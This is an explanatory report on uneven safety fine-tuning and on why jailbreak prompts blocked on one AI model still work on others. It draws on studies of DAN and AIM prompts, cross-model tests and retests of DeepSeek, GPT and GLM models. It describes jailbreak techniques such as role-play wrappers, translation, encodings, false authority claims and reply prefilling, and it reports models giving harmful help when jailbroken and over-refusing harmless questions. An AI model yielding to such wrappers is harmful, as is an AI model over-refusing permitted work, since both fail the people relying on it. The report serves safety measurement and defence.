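# Uneven safety fine-tuning across AI models, and why patched jailbreak prompts keep working elsewhere

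## Safety fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts and what it means to patch one

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models to help with most requests and refuse others, such as requests for instructions for a weapon or a script for defrauding someone. A jailbreak prompt is text that gets a model to answer a request it would refuse if the user asked directly. Many such prompts circulate in public, and a developer that learns of one can try to change its models so that the prompt stops working. This doesn't change other developers' models, so the prompt may still work on them. How far a fix reaches depends on what the developer changed, which depends on how a model comes to refuse requests.

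### From text predictor to a model that refuses

Pretraining, the first stage of training, gives a model its knowledge and fluency but very little reluctance to answer harmful requests. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured this on OLMo 3 7B, a small model whose makers release copies from successive stages of training. They gave each copy harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public test set, and had another model judge the answers. The copy fresh from pretraining gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, and the finished assistant did so 3.9% of the time. Safety fine-tuning is the training between these two stages that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

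It usually begins with worked examples. The developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, then trains the model to imitate both. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, writes the quantity that this training drives down as a weighted sum:

loss = α × (loss on the refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on the helpful answers)

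Each loss is large when the model gives a low probability to the response in the example. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much refusing counts relative to helping. A high α may make the model safer but less useful, and no single value is correct. Developers also decide for themselves what counts as harmful and collect their own examples, so two models can behave quite differently after this step, even before anyone attacks them.

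Preference training comes next. People or another model compare pairs of responses, and training shifts the model being trained toward the better response in each pair. For a harmful request, the better response is normally a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict the results of these comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs (*Localizing Safety Alignment*, 2026).

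More training does not always make a model safer. In OLMo 3's assistant branch, Latif and colleagues found an unsafe rate of 3.0% after the supervised examples alone. The rate rose during DPO, and a final round of reinforcement learning brought it back only to 3.9%. Scores in the model's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), suggest that the later stages made the model easier to work with but also easier to fool. On WildJailbreak, a test that includes disguised requests, its score on harmful requests fell from 80.9 after the supervised stage to 69.1 at the end, while its score on harmless ones rose from 88.1 to 98.0.

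Developers also train models to refuse known attacks. Red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave before outsiders do, collect prompts that get past its refusals, and the developer adds these to the training data, paired with refusals. Some of this training data is public. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models on an open recipe whose safety data includes jailbreaks written by real users. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes another method, deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used to teach both refusal and resistance to jailbreaks. The model learns to reason about a written policy before it answers.

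Whatever the mixture, refusal ends up as something the model has learned, and later training or an unusual prompt may disturb it.

### The wrapper and the request inside it

Most jailbreak prompts have two separable parts, a harmful request and the wrapper around it. The wrapper might be a role-play scenario, a translation into a language that safety training covered thinly, an encoding, or a demand for output in an odd format. In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) write this as *x = w(d(I))*, where *I* is a person's intent, *d(I)* is the direct request that states it plainly, and *w* is the wrapper that turns that request into the prompt *x* that the model receives. An attacker can therefore change *I* and reuse the same *w* for a different crime.

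Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts from the HarmBench benchmark, each of which puts one of 300 harmful requests into one of 91 jailbreak wrappers. Because the wrappers and requests recur across prompts, they could estimate how strong each wrapper is and how hard each request is to refuse. Beyond these two factors, some of a prompt's success came from the particular pairing of wrapper and request, and this effect was consistent enough to appear again in a second copy of the same model. A wrapper that works with one request may therefore fail with another, so a single demonstration is little evidence of how general a jailbreak is.

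The distinction also affects what a fix achieves. A developer can block the exact text of a known prompt, but a reworded version may get through. The developer can also block the wrapper, or try to make the model recognise harmful intent in any form. Targeting intent is much harder than it sounds. Wu and colleagues point out that training on wrapped harmful requests without wrapped harmless ones may teach the model to refuse the wrapper itself. Such a model refuses a harmless question in role-play form and can still answer a harmful one in a form its training didn't cover.

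To fix this, they trained models on 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests put through the same seven kinds of wrapper, so that the wrapper no longer indicated whether a request was harmful. Across three small models, the stricter version of this training cut the average success rate of 15 unfamiliar families of attack from 47.2% to 9.7%. A fix can therefore work well beyond the prompts it was designed to block. However, the training also made one of the three models, Qwen2.5-7B, refuse 56.0% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, up from 25.7%.

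### Where a patch can go

Here, a patch is any change meant to stop a known jailbreak prompt. A company that runs its own model can retrain it or intervene at several other points between the user's prompt and the reply, because it controls the whole process.

| Where the patch goes | What the developer changes | Does it travel with downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights (the model's learned parameters) | Trains the model further, with the known prompt or others like it among the examples | Yes, until someone retrains the copy |
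| Filters and monitors | Adds a separate program that blocks requests or replies, or that reads the model's internal state as it writes | No |
| The system prompt | Adds standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message | No, though anyone who has the text can paste it in |
| The interface | Removes an option that the attack needs | No |

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes one developer using all four places at once. On top of safety training, xAI put a refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks into the system prompt, and found that both greatly reduced harmful answers. Input filters reject whole classes of request, among them biological and chemical weapons. The web version of Grok 4 accepts no custom system prompt from users, so an attack that depends on writing one has nowhere to go. The same attack remains possible through the programming interface that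 xAI sells to businesses, where xAI measured an answer rate of 0.01 under it. A restriction on the interface leaves the model exactly as susceptible as before and merely takes away one way of getting at it.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI warns in the technical report for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that obfuscation or indirect phrasing often gets past filters that read only text. It recommends filters that recognise common encodings and take the earlier conversation into account, and advises developers to use filters as one layer among several. Developers are combining safeguards this way, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by a panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. As a result, an outsider who sees a prompt fail usually cannot tell which layer stopped it.

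The difference matters in practice for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. OpenAI says that companies building on its gpt-oss models will in some cases need to add safeguards to match the protection around the models it hosts. OpenAI cannot add mitigations or revoke access once the weights are out. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar asymmetry in fixing weaknesses. A host can roll out a fix to every user at once, whereas an update to an open-weight model works only if the people running it install it, and copies with the old weakness stay in circulation.

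Someone with a copy of a model's weights can undo even a patch made in the weights themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which further training on harmful examples disabled a model's safeguards, which makes a jailbreak prompt unnecessary.

### Counting successes

Take two invented models, A and B. A tester puts the same 100 harmful requests to each, directly and once per request, and each model refuses 99. The baseline rate, meaning the share of harmful requests a model answers with no jailbreak involved, is 1% for both. The tester then places every request inside the same wrapper. A answers 5 of them and B answers 80. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge decides drew out harmful help, is 5% for A and 80% for B. On direct requests alone the two looked equally safe. (The Resilience Gap of Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in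 *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, is the drop in safe responses between the two conditions: 4 points for A and 79 for B.)

The example is clean because both models are tested with the same wrapper, number of tries and judge. These often vary between published figures. If each try on a request succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 0.05 and *K* at 10, that is about 40%, so allowing ten tries per request would raise Model A's rate from 5% to about 40% with no change to the model. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the formula is only a guide, but *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect even without a jailbreak. Llama 2-7B, an older open-weight model, scored 0% on 50 direct requests in the paper's main test. When 100 answers were collected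 to each of the same requests, one of the paper's three judges, the language model Qwen3-30B, found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Baseline rates, like attack success rates, therefore need to be reported with the number of tries.

The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. The measured success rate was 96.0% with a crude judge that counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when Qwen3-30B rated how specific and convincing each reply was. When the team read 50 of the selected replies from one model, 31 had only translated the request back into English. Because of cases like this, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparisons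 of unlike things.

### Three claims in one

The statement that patched jailbreak prompts keep working elsewhere because safety fine-tuning is uneven contains three claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched:

1. Robustness differs between models.
2. Prompts blocked on one model still work on others.
3. Differences in safety fine-tuning are the cause.

To show that robustness differs, a tester has to run the same attacks on several models with the same judge and the same number of tries. The word "frontier" describes a model's capability, not its defenses. Tse and colleagues use it for models whose abilities in risky domains approach or match the best available. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four frontier models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. It defines a universal jailbreak as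 one reusable attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimated costs differed by more than a hundredfold.

Developers' own figures don't always show a spread like that. xAI (2026) reported that Grok 4.20 gave violating answers at a rate of 0.00 to direct requests and at most 0.02 under jailbreaks. In July, FAR.AI found its cheapest universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, a later xAI model. The two results are compatible because the models differ and because xAI measured how often a given set of jailbreaks worked, while FAR.AI measured how much it cost to find one that did.

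Only a replay test can show whether a jailbreak prompt patched on one model still works on another. The tester takes a known prompt, confirms that it used to work on the first model and no longer does, and tries it unchanged on the second. Comparing the models' overall robustness is not enough. Two models might each be vulnerable to 20 of 100 known prompts, with no prompt working on both. They would be equally robust by count, yet every prompt patched on the first could still work on the second. Alternatively, the second model could be far weaker in general but resist the one prompt that the first model's developer has just blocked.

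The causal claim is the hardest of the three to support. When a prompt fails on one hosted assistant and works on another, the cause may be a filter rather than training. Even between bare models, the difference can come from the random seed used in pretraining, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues took 25 pretraining datasets and, for each, three models that differed only in this seed, then gave all the models the same safety training. Two models from the same pretraining run broke on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. For two models from different runs on identical data, the correlation fell to 0.811. The same wrapper worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs that differed in pretraining seed.

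These models have a billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than any commercial assistant. The experiment shows that two models can have different weaknesses even when their developers have done nothing differently. But because safety training was the same throughout the main comparison, it cannot show how much more a difference in that training would add. Showing that safety fine-tuning is responsible would require comparing models that differ in that training and little else.

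## How developers patch known prompts, and what repeated tests over time found

A developer can only patch a jailbreak prompt that it knows about, and the people who share these prompts sometimes try to keep them hidden. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks, and traced how the jailbreaks spread. They usually appeared first on Reddit or the chat platform Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites 23 days later on average. One group of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to those websites. This may be because people had asked each other in Discord comments not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

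### From discovery to retest

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a thorough developer would respond to jailbreaks. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, and this one concerns an imaginary company whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The company collects jailbreaks from its own filters, the internet and a bounty scheme that pays people to report them. It also buys them on black markets if the price drops to what a novice might pay. Every 24 hours it retrains the assistant and its filters on the new jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is still heading towards an agreed limit, the company has one month to reduce it, if necessary by restricting access.

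Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the month is arbitrary. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards, and the risk took three months to cross the limit, so a month was quick enough. A month would be too slow for harm that someone could cause within days.

Their risk model also gives a way to say what a patch is worth. Suppose a person makes *Q* requests a day, and let *E(r)* be the total time they spend getting past the safeguards to have *r* requests answered. If *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*t*) is their chance of causing the harm after *t* days with an unprotected assistant, and *p*<sub>post</sub>(*t*) is the same chance with safeguards in place, then:

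*p*<sub>post</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E(r)*) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

Safeguards delay the person without changing what the answers are worth. At three requests a day, 30 answers take 10 days. If finding jailbreaks that work takes another 40 days, the person gets the last answer on day 50 instead of day 10, and many will have given up by then. A patch helps because it makes them look for another jailbreak, which increases *E(r)*. But the equation covers only one company's assistant. Someone whose prompt still works on a competitor's model can switch to it, and then *E(r)* for the patched assistant no longer describes the delay they face.

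Outside researchers usually report a jailbreak to the developers whose models they broke, so whether the competitor learns of the prompt depends largely on who tested which models. FAR.AI describes one such case in its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). Its researchers got past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards, and OpenAI mitigated the weakness before deploying the model. FAR.AI also warns there that we are "only as safe as the most vulnerable model" and calls for every advanced system to get this level of scrutiny.

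Reports can also go unanswered. Shen and colleagues sent their findings to OpenAI, Zhipu AI, Databricks, the research group LMSYS and the prompt-sharing site FlowGPT, but only LMSYS had acknowledged them by the time the team submitted the paper. The paper does not list Google as a recipient, although the team had tested Google's PaLM 2.

FAR.AI also measured how often models agreed to persuade people of harmful ideas, such as joining an extremist group, when asked directly, without a jailbreak. It disclosed the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The next versions it tested attempted this far less often, with the rate falling by more than 50 percentage points in some cases, and FAR.AI credits its disclosure with prompting fixes at OpenAI and Google. This is good evidence that the reported problem improved. However, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were new models that would have differed from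 their predecessors anyway, so the fixes may not explain the whole drop. A lower rate on direct requests is also weak evidence about how well the models resist jailbreaks.

*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports a retest of a jailbreak method that had worked on frontier models in May 2026. After disclosing the method, its inventors tried it on GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, where it succeeded much less often but still worked some of the time. The other attacks in the comparison either failed or were blocked before reaching the model, which suggests a filter. The retest does not show how much of the drop came from the disclosure and how much from other changes between model generations.

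An attacker whose prompt has been patched would probably edit it, so a test that only repeats the reported prompt is incomplete. Clymer and colleagues propose a test in which the developer makes several edited versions of any jailbreak a red-teamer finds. Each version goes to a different red-teamer, who tries to keep getting answers as the developer issues patches. The developer also has to patch faster in the test than it would in service. A novice could use only about three answers a day, so the paper's hypothetical developer patches after every three answered requests as well as every 24 hours. Otherwise a red-teamer could use one new jailbreak on the entire list of test requests before the first patch, and the test would greatly understate how useful patching is.

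### How quickly a fix goes out of date

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its safety training often lags months or more behind the latest attacks. A separate filter that detects jailbreaks is much cheaper to update. To find out how often a filter needs updating, the researchers assembled about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023, and trained a filter on the first month. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% at first to 5.5% nine months later.

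Retraining the detector every week fixed this, even without human labels. Each week the detector classified the new prompts, and the team then trained it on those classifications as if they were correct. Over the whole period it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, which is as good as the result with human labels. This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually, so the previous week's detector could still recognise most of the new prompts.

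The same detector did not work for unfamiliar kinds of attack. It caught only 14% and 10% of the prompts that drew out harmful replies from two automated methods absent from the data. A second system caught 79% and 51%. It separates the suspected wrapper from the request inside, puts ten other harmful requests into the wrapper, and checks whether a model answers them. Because the system tests a wrapper's effect, it can catch wrappers unlike any seen before.

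These figures probably overstate how well the filter works. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers do not adapt to the detector, but real attackers rewrite prompts that stop working. They also simulated some 3,000 of their jailbreak samples by drawing repeatedly on 76 prompts from the website JailbreakChat, according to how many votes each had.

The best-known case of such rewriting is the series of "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts, which tell ChatGPT to play a character without restrictions. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) tried four of these prompts on 40 forbidden questions, five times each. DAN 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, DAN 7.0 in 196, DAN 8.6 in 197 and DAN 9.0 in all 200. They attribute the difference to OpenAI having noticed the older versions and begun to block them, which drove users to write new ones.

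This is plausible, but the numbers don't establish it. Showing that a prompt has lost its power requires testing it before and after, and nobody ran DAN 5.0 on an earlier version of ChatGPT for comparison. It may have been the weakest of the four from the start. Liu and colleagues list the same creation date, 25 February 2023, for DAN 5.0, 7.0 and 8.6, so the dates don't settle the question either.

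### The same prompts on later versions

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested a single public jailbreak on the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models behind ChatGPT at the time. They wrote 100 questions that a model should not answer directly and asked each one both on its own and inside the jailbreak, a role-play prompt called AIM that had more votes than any other on JailbreakChat.

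GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions placed inside the AIM jailbreak prompt in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5 went from 100% to 96%, a difference of four questions that could easily be chance. The same company made both models and updated both over those three months, but only GPT-4 became much harder to break with this public prompt. A developer's fix for one model can therefore fail to reach its other models, let alone a competitor's.

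OpenAI may not have patched AIM at all. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same questions without the AIM prompt, the share it answered also fell, from 21% to 5%. Its response rate on a harmless opinion survey fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. GPT-4 had become more reluctant to answer in general, and its resistance to AIM may have been a side effect. GPT-3.5 answered slightly more of the questions asked without AIM, up from 2% to 8%.

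Shen and colleagues also found almost no change in GPT-3.5 between March and June, using many more prompts. They chose 55 prompts, five from each of the 11 largest groups of similar jailbreaks, and combined each with 390 questions on topics that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They then tested a third version, from November.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Questions asked directly | Average over the 55 prompts | Most successful prompt |
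|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

(The percentages are the share of questions answered. The direct rate is high because the list includes political campaigning and legal or financial advice, which the policy prohibited but the models often gave.)

By November, 39 of the 55 prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time, including the ones that had worked best before. This drop looks much more like a deliberate patch than the change in GPT-4 does, because the success rate for direct questions stayed almost the same.

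Some users waited about three months for a more resistant version of GPT-3.5. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, retested a set of attacks every two weeks on whatever versions OpenAI supplied under the general names GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 16 February 2024, OpenAI switched the GPT-3.5 name from the June 2023 version to one from January 2024, and nearly all of the attacks on it weakened that day. Handwritten jailbreaks and most of those based on encoding or translation largely stopped working, while three automated methods that generate fresh prompts held up relatively well. A more resistant version had existed since November, but software that requested GPT-3.5 by its general name kept getting the June version until the switch. GPT-4's general name pointed to its June 2023 version throughout, and its results barely changed.

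Chu and colleagues saw small fluctuations even when the version stayed the same, and they suspect minor updates caused them. They write that OpenAI often improved safety without release notes, so an outsider could notice a change without learning what it was.

Tests on newer models mostly show progress too. *JailMeter* (2026) reports results for 11 published jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models. Success rates fell in newer models, most clearly within the same family. Several of these methods revise the prompt during the attack rather than replaying a fixed one, so the decline suggests that the newer models resist more than the exact wording of old attacks.

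An update can also make a model less robust. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares three Claude models under matched attacks by an automated attacker. Robustness improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but most of that gain was lost in Fable 5.1, a minor update. Opus 4.8 was weakest on operational and technical requests, Fable 5 on informational ones, and Fable 5.1 on those involving persuasion. A customer who relied on the Fable 5 safety assessment after updating would therefore have been wrong about both how robust the model was and where it was likely to fail. The study recommends testing every version separately.

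### A patch that recognised the wrapper

In the GPT-3.5 table, the model answered just as many direct harmful questions after the November patch as before, but its response to the jailbreak prompts changed. This suggests that OpenAI had not made the model better at recognising harmful requests. If it had, the model should have answered fewer of them when asked directly.

Shen and colleagues checked this by putting harmless questions into the prompts that had stopped working. The November version still refused to answer "what is the result of 1 + 1" when the question was inside one of these prompts. The sum is harmless, so the model must have been reacting to the text around it. Wu and colleagues warned that safety training could have this effect, although a filter that recognises popular jailbreaks would have it too.

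Meta's models showed a similar pattern. When Chu and colleagues put 160 forbidden questions directly to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each model answered about 39% of them. But both answered none when the questions were placed inside the AIM jailbreak prompt, and between 0% and 2% with two other popular jailbreak prompts. Chu and colleagues suggest that the Llama models may be detecting unusual features of jailbreak prompts as well as harmful content.

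A patch of this kind stops people who copy a famous prompt but does less against someone willing to edit it. Most people who share jailbreaks are not dedicated, as 79% of the accounts that Shen and colleagues found posting them had done so only once. When the team altered the 55 prompts through automatic paraphrasing, translation and misspelling, the average success rate on the November version rose from 10.3% to between 26.9% and 38.8%, depending on the method. The success rate of the best single prompt rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. The averages were still well below June's 67.1%, so the patch still partly worked against altered prompts.

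It also protected less well against obscure prompts. The team tested 129 jailbreaks from outside the 11 largest groups, and three still worked more than 80% of the time in November. Two came from Discord and the third from FlowGPT. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had trained or filtered against the prompts it saw most often.

That remains a guess, because OpenAI never said what it had done. Shen and colleagues mention only an "undisclosed safeguard", and their tests cannot show whether it was in the model's weights or in a filter around them. OpenAI has since retired these versions, so no one can now ask the June 2023 GPT-4 for 1 + 1 inside the AIM prompt to check whether that change was also a reaction to the wrapper.

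### Known prompts on other companies' models

Most of the jailbreaks circulating in 2023 targeted ChatGPT, but they often worked on other models too. Shen and colleagues ran their 55 prompts on six models from five developers, including the March versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Model | Developer | Questions asked directly | Average over the 55 prompts | Most successful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
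| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | Zhipu AI | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna | LMSYS | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
| Dolly | Databricks | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |

At least one prompt broke each model almost completely. Dolly answered most of the questions even without a jailbreak, so the prompts could raise its average only a little. On average, they seem to have raised PaLM 2's answer rate by only 2.7 points, but that figure combines two opposite effects. They raised the rate from 12.7% to 49.3% on questions about illegal activity and lowered it from 98.7% to 72.3% on political campaigning. Some jailbreak prompts are so strange that a model refuses requests it would otherwise have answered.

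GPT-3.5 was still vulnerable when the team compared the six models, so the comparison did not strictly test whether patched prompts keep working elsewhere. But ChatGLM, Vicuna and Dolly are open-weight models, and unchanged downloaded copies will keep responding to the old prompts as they did in 2023, so the claim that prompts patched on one model still work on others is hard to dispute for these three.

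The success rate of AIM, a public prompt, varied widely between models. Chu and colleagues used the same questions and the same judge for every model. AIM succeeded on 99% of questions with GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, 93% with ChatGLM3, 88% with PaLM 2, 62% with GPT-4, 13% with Llama 2 and 0% with the two later Llama models.

The clearest evidence against jailbreak prompts carrying over to other companies' chatbots comes from Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MASTERKEY*. They took 85 existing prompts, replaced words such as "ChatGPT" with the name of the chatbot they were testing, and tried them on OpenAI's chatbots, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The prompts succeeded 21% of the time on GPT-3.5, an original target, but less than 1% of the time on Bard and Bing Chat.

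Deng and colleagues think the reason was extra filtering. They inferred from response times that Bard and Bing Chat were checking replies for forbidden content while generating them. The results for PaLM 2 fit this explanation. Shen and colleagues tested that model through Google's programming interface rather than through Bard, and their best prompt worked 91% of the time. The two teams used different questions and judged success differently, so the gap between their figures is only suggestive.

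A few months earlier, Liu and colleagues, many of whom also worked on MASTERKEY, had reported much higher success rates for public jailbreaks on GPT-3.5. Excluding two topics on which OpenAI's models refused nothing, their counts come to 83% for GPT-3.5 and 66% for GPT-4. The drop from 83% to MASTERKEY's 21% on GPT-3.5 could mean that OpenAI had patched many of the prompts in between, but it could also come from testing the chatbot instead of the model behind it, or from the choice of questions. Without a record of OpenAI's updates, we can't tell which explanation is right.

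Bard and Bing Chat resisted prompts that people had written mainly to break ChatGPT, but they did much worse against prompts produced with their own defences in mind. Deng and colleagues generated these by training a language model on successful jailbreaks. The new prompts worked 14.5% of the time on Bard and 13.6% on Bing Chat.

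## Publicly known prompts tried on newly released models

A developer preparing a new model can fix the vulnerabilities that people found in the last one. In May 2026, researchers at FAR.AI found that DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, had left at least one unfixed.

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official API. The model refused all their harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then tried a jailbreak prompt that someone had written for the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. The unmodified prompt had a 100% success rate on V4-Pro in every domain.

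The team also tried two attacks that took longer to prepare:

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public prompt for V3.2 | The user's message | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of authority | The user's message and the system prompt | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Text inserted at the start of the model's reply | Both of these and the opening of the reply | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

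Reusing the public prompt took the least effort and access of the three methods. DeepSeek could stop the other two by removing options from its interface, but the public prompt works in an ordinary message.

A lenient judge probably explains little of this result. Struppek and colleagues found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding, and its answers to the harmful requests were detailed.

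The team concludes that any changes DeepSeek made to the model's safeguards failed to address a publicly known weakness. The result supports this and shows that a weakness passed from one model to the next within a family. It doesn't show a patched prompt working elsewhere. The team reports no test of the prompt on another developer's model and no sign that anyone had ever blocked it, so its failure elsewhere is only an assumption.

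### One prompt or many

Other old attacks mostly failed on the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. In 2026 the cloud company Ubicloud tested several models with attacks from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The attacks came from PAIR and GCG, two automated methods that researchers published in 2023. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 93.5 out of 100 for resistance, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, both scored 100. The few attacks that succeeded on DeepSeek's model failed on the other two in the same test.

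Ubicloud's score of 93.5 and FAR.AI's success rate of 100% can both be right for the same model. FAR.AI's figure is the success rate of a single prompt across harmful requests, while Ubicloud's score is closer to an average over many prompts. If one prompt out of 30 works on every request and the other 29 never work, the best prompt has a success rate of 100%, but the average across all 30 is 3.3%.

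An attacker needs only the most effective prompt, so FAR.AI's figure is the more worrying one for someone choosing a model to build on, even if nearly every other old prompt has stopped working. The figure is not the share of old prompts that still work on V4-Pro, which FAR.AI did not measure.

### Public jailbreaks on Chinese and American models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs public jailbreaks on models from several developers, which lets it see whether an attack that works on one fails on another. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly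 malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

Compared with the V4-Pro test, this is much better evidence that a known technique can fail on some developers' models and work on another's. But NIST does not report that the technique had ever worked on the American models, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have patched it or may never have been vulnerable to it.

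The comparison may also have been uneven. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the developers' interfaces. CAISI could have done this only for DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of the others. DeepSeek's models would then have been tested on the jailbreaks without any outside filter, while GPT-5 and Opus 4 may have had one.

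TechRepublic reports that the American models complied 5 to 12% of the time. If that range includes the open-weight gpt-oss running without filters, then filters cannot explain the whole gap, and something in the weights must have made gpt-oss more resistant than R1-0528.

CAISI's role is political as well as technical. NIST's announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates", and presents the evaluation as part of President Trump's plan for AI. This is a reason to look closely at how the evaluation was set up, though CAISI's next results were more favourable to a Chinese model.

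### GLM-5.2 and the best of 30 jailbreaks

That model was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026. Z.ai was formerly called Zhipu AI, and its ChatGLM was among the models that Shen and colleagues jailbroke in 2023. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust to jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models in the comparison.

For the cyber part of the test, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with offensive hacking. Each was a single message with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many hacking tasks are also part of legitimate security work. CAISI first sent the requests directly. It then selected the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model and reported the model's results with it.

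In the grid, this is the best row. A low score is strong evidence that the model resists the whole collection, since the other 29 jailbreaks can do no better than the best one. If the best of the 30 rarely works on model A, then the one that works best on model B rarely works on A either, so there is no need to test that prompt on A separately.

However, picking the best of many jailbreaks can inflate the score. Suppose all 30 jailbreaks have a true success rate of 10% and CAISI tries each on 30 requests. The average jailbreak would succeed three times, but if the results were independent, the luckiest of the 30 would succeed between six and seven times on average, a rate of about 22%. A tester can avoid this by choosing the jailbreak on one set of requests and measuring it on another. CAISI did so in a separate test of attacks on AI agents, but doesn't mention doing so for the jailbreaks.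 The inflation would affect every model in the comparison, so it matters more for the size of a score than for the ranking.

CAISI also tested the Chinese and American models differently. It downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 and ran them on its own servers without added filters, as a person hosting them might. It reached the American models through their developers' interfaces, with the filters that the public gets. CAISI warns that the Chinese developers' own interfaces might give different results. A gap between GLM-5.2 and an American model could therefore come from either training or filters. Comparing GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4 is a better way to study uneven training, because both ran without added filters and any gap must come from the models themselves.

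GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious cyber requests, with or without a jailbreak. It did worse on sensitive biology questions, answering more of them than the American models but fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI also measured how detailed the answers were by counting how many of the keywords relevant to each request they contained. In both domains, jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed. Someone who got past GLM-5.2's refusal could therefore get a less informative answer, whereas V4-Pro lost almost nothing when FAR.AI jailbroke it.

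Reports from hackers seem to contradict CAISI. In June, a consultant at the security firm GuidePoint told Axios that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak for hacking. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), some had found that claiming a defensive purpose was enough.

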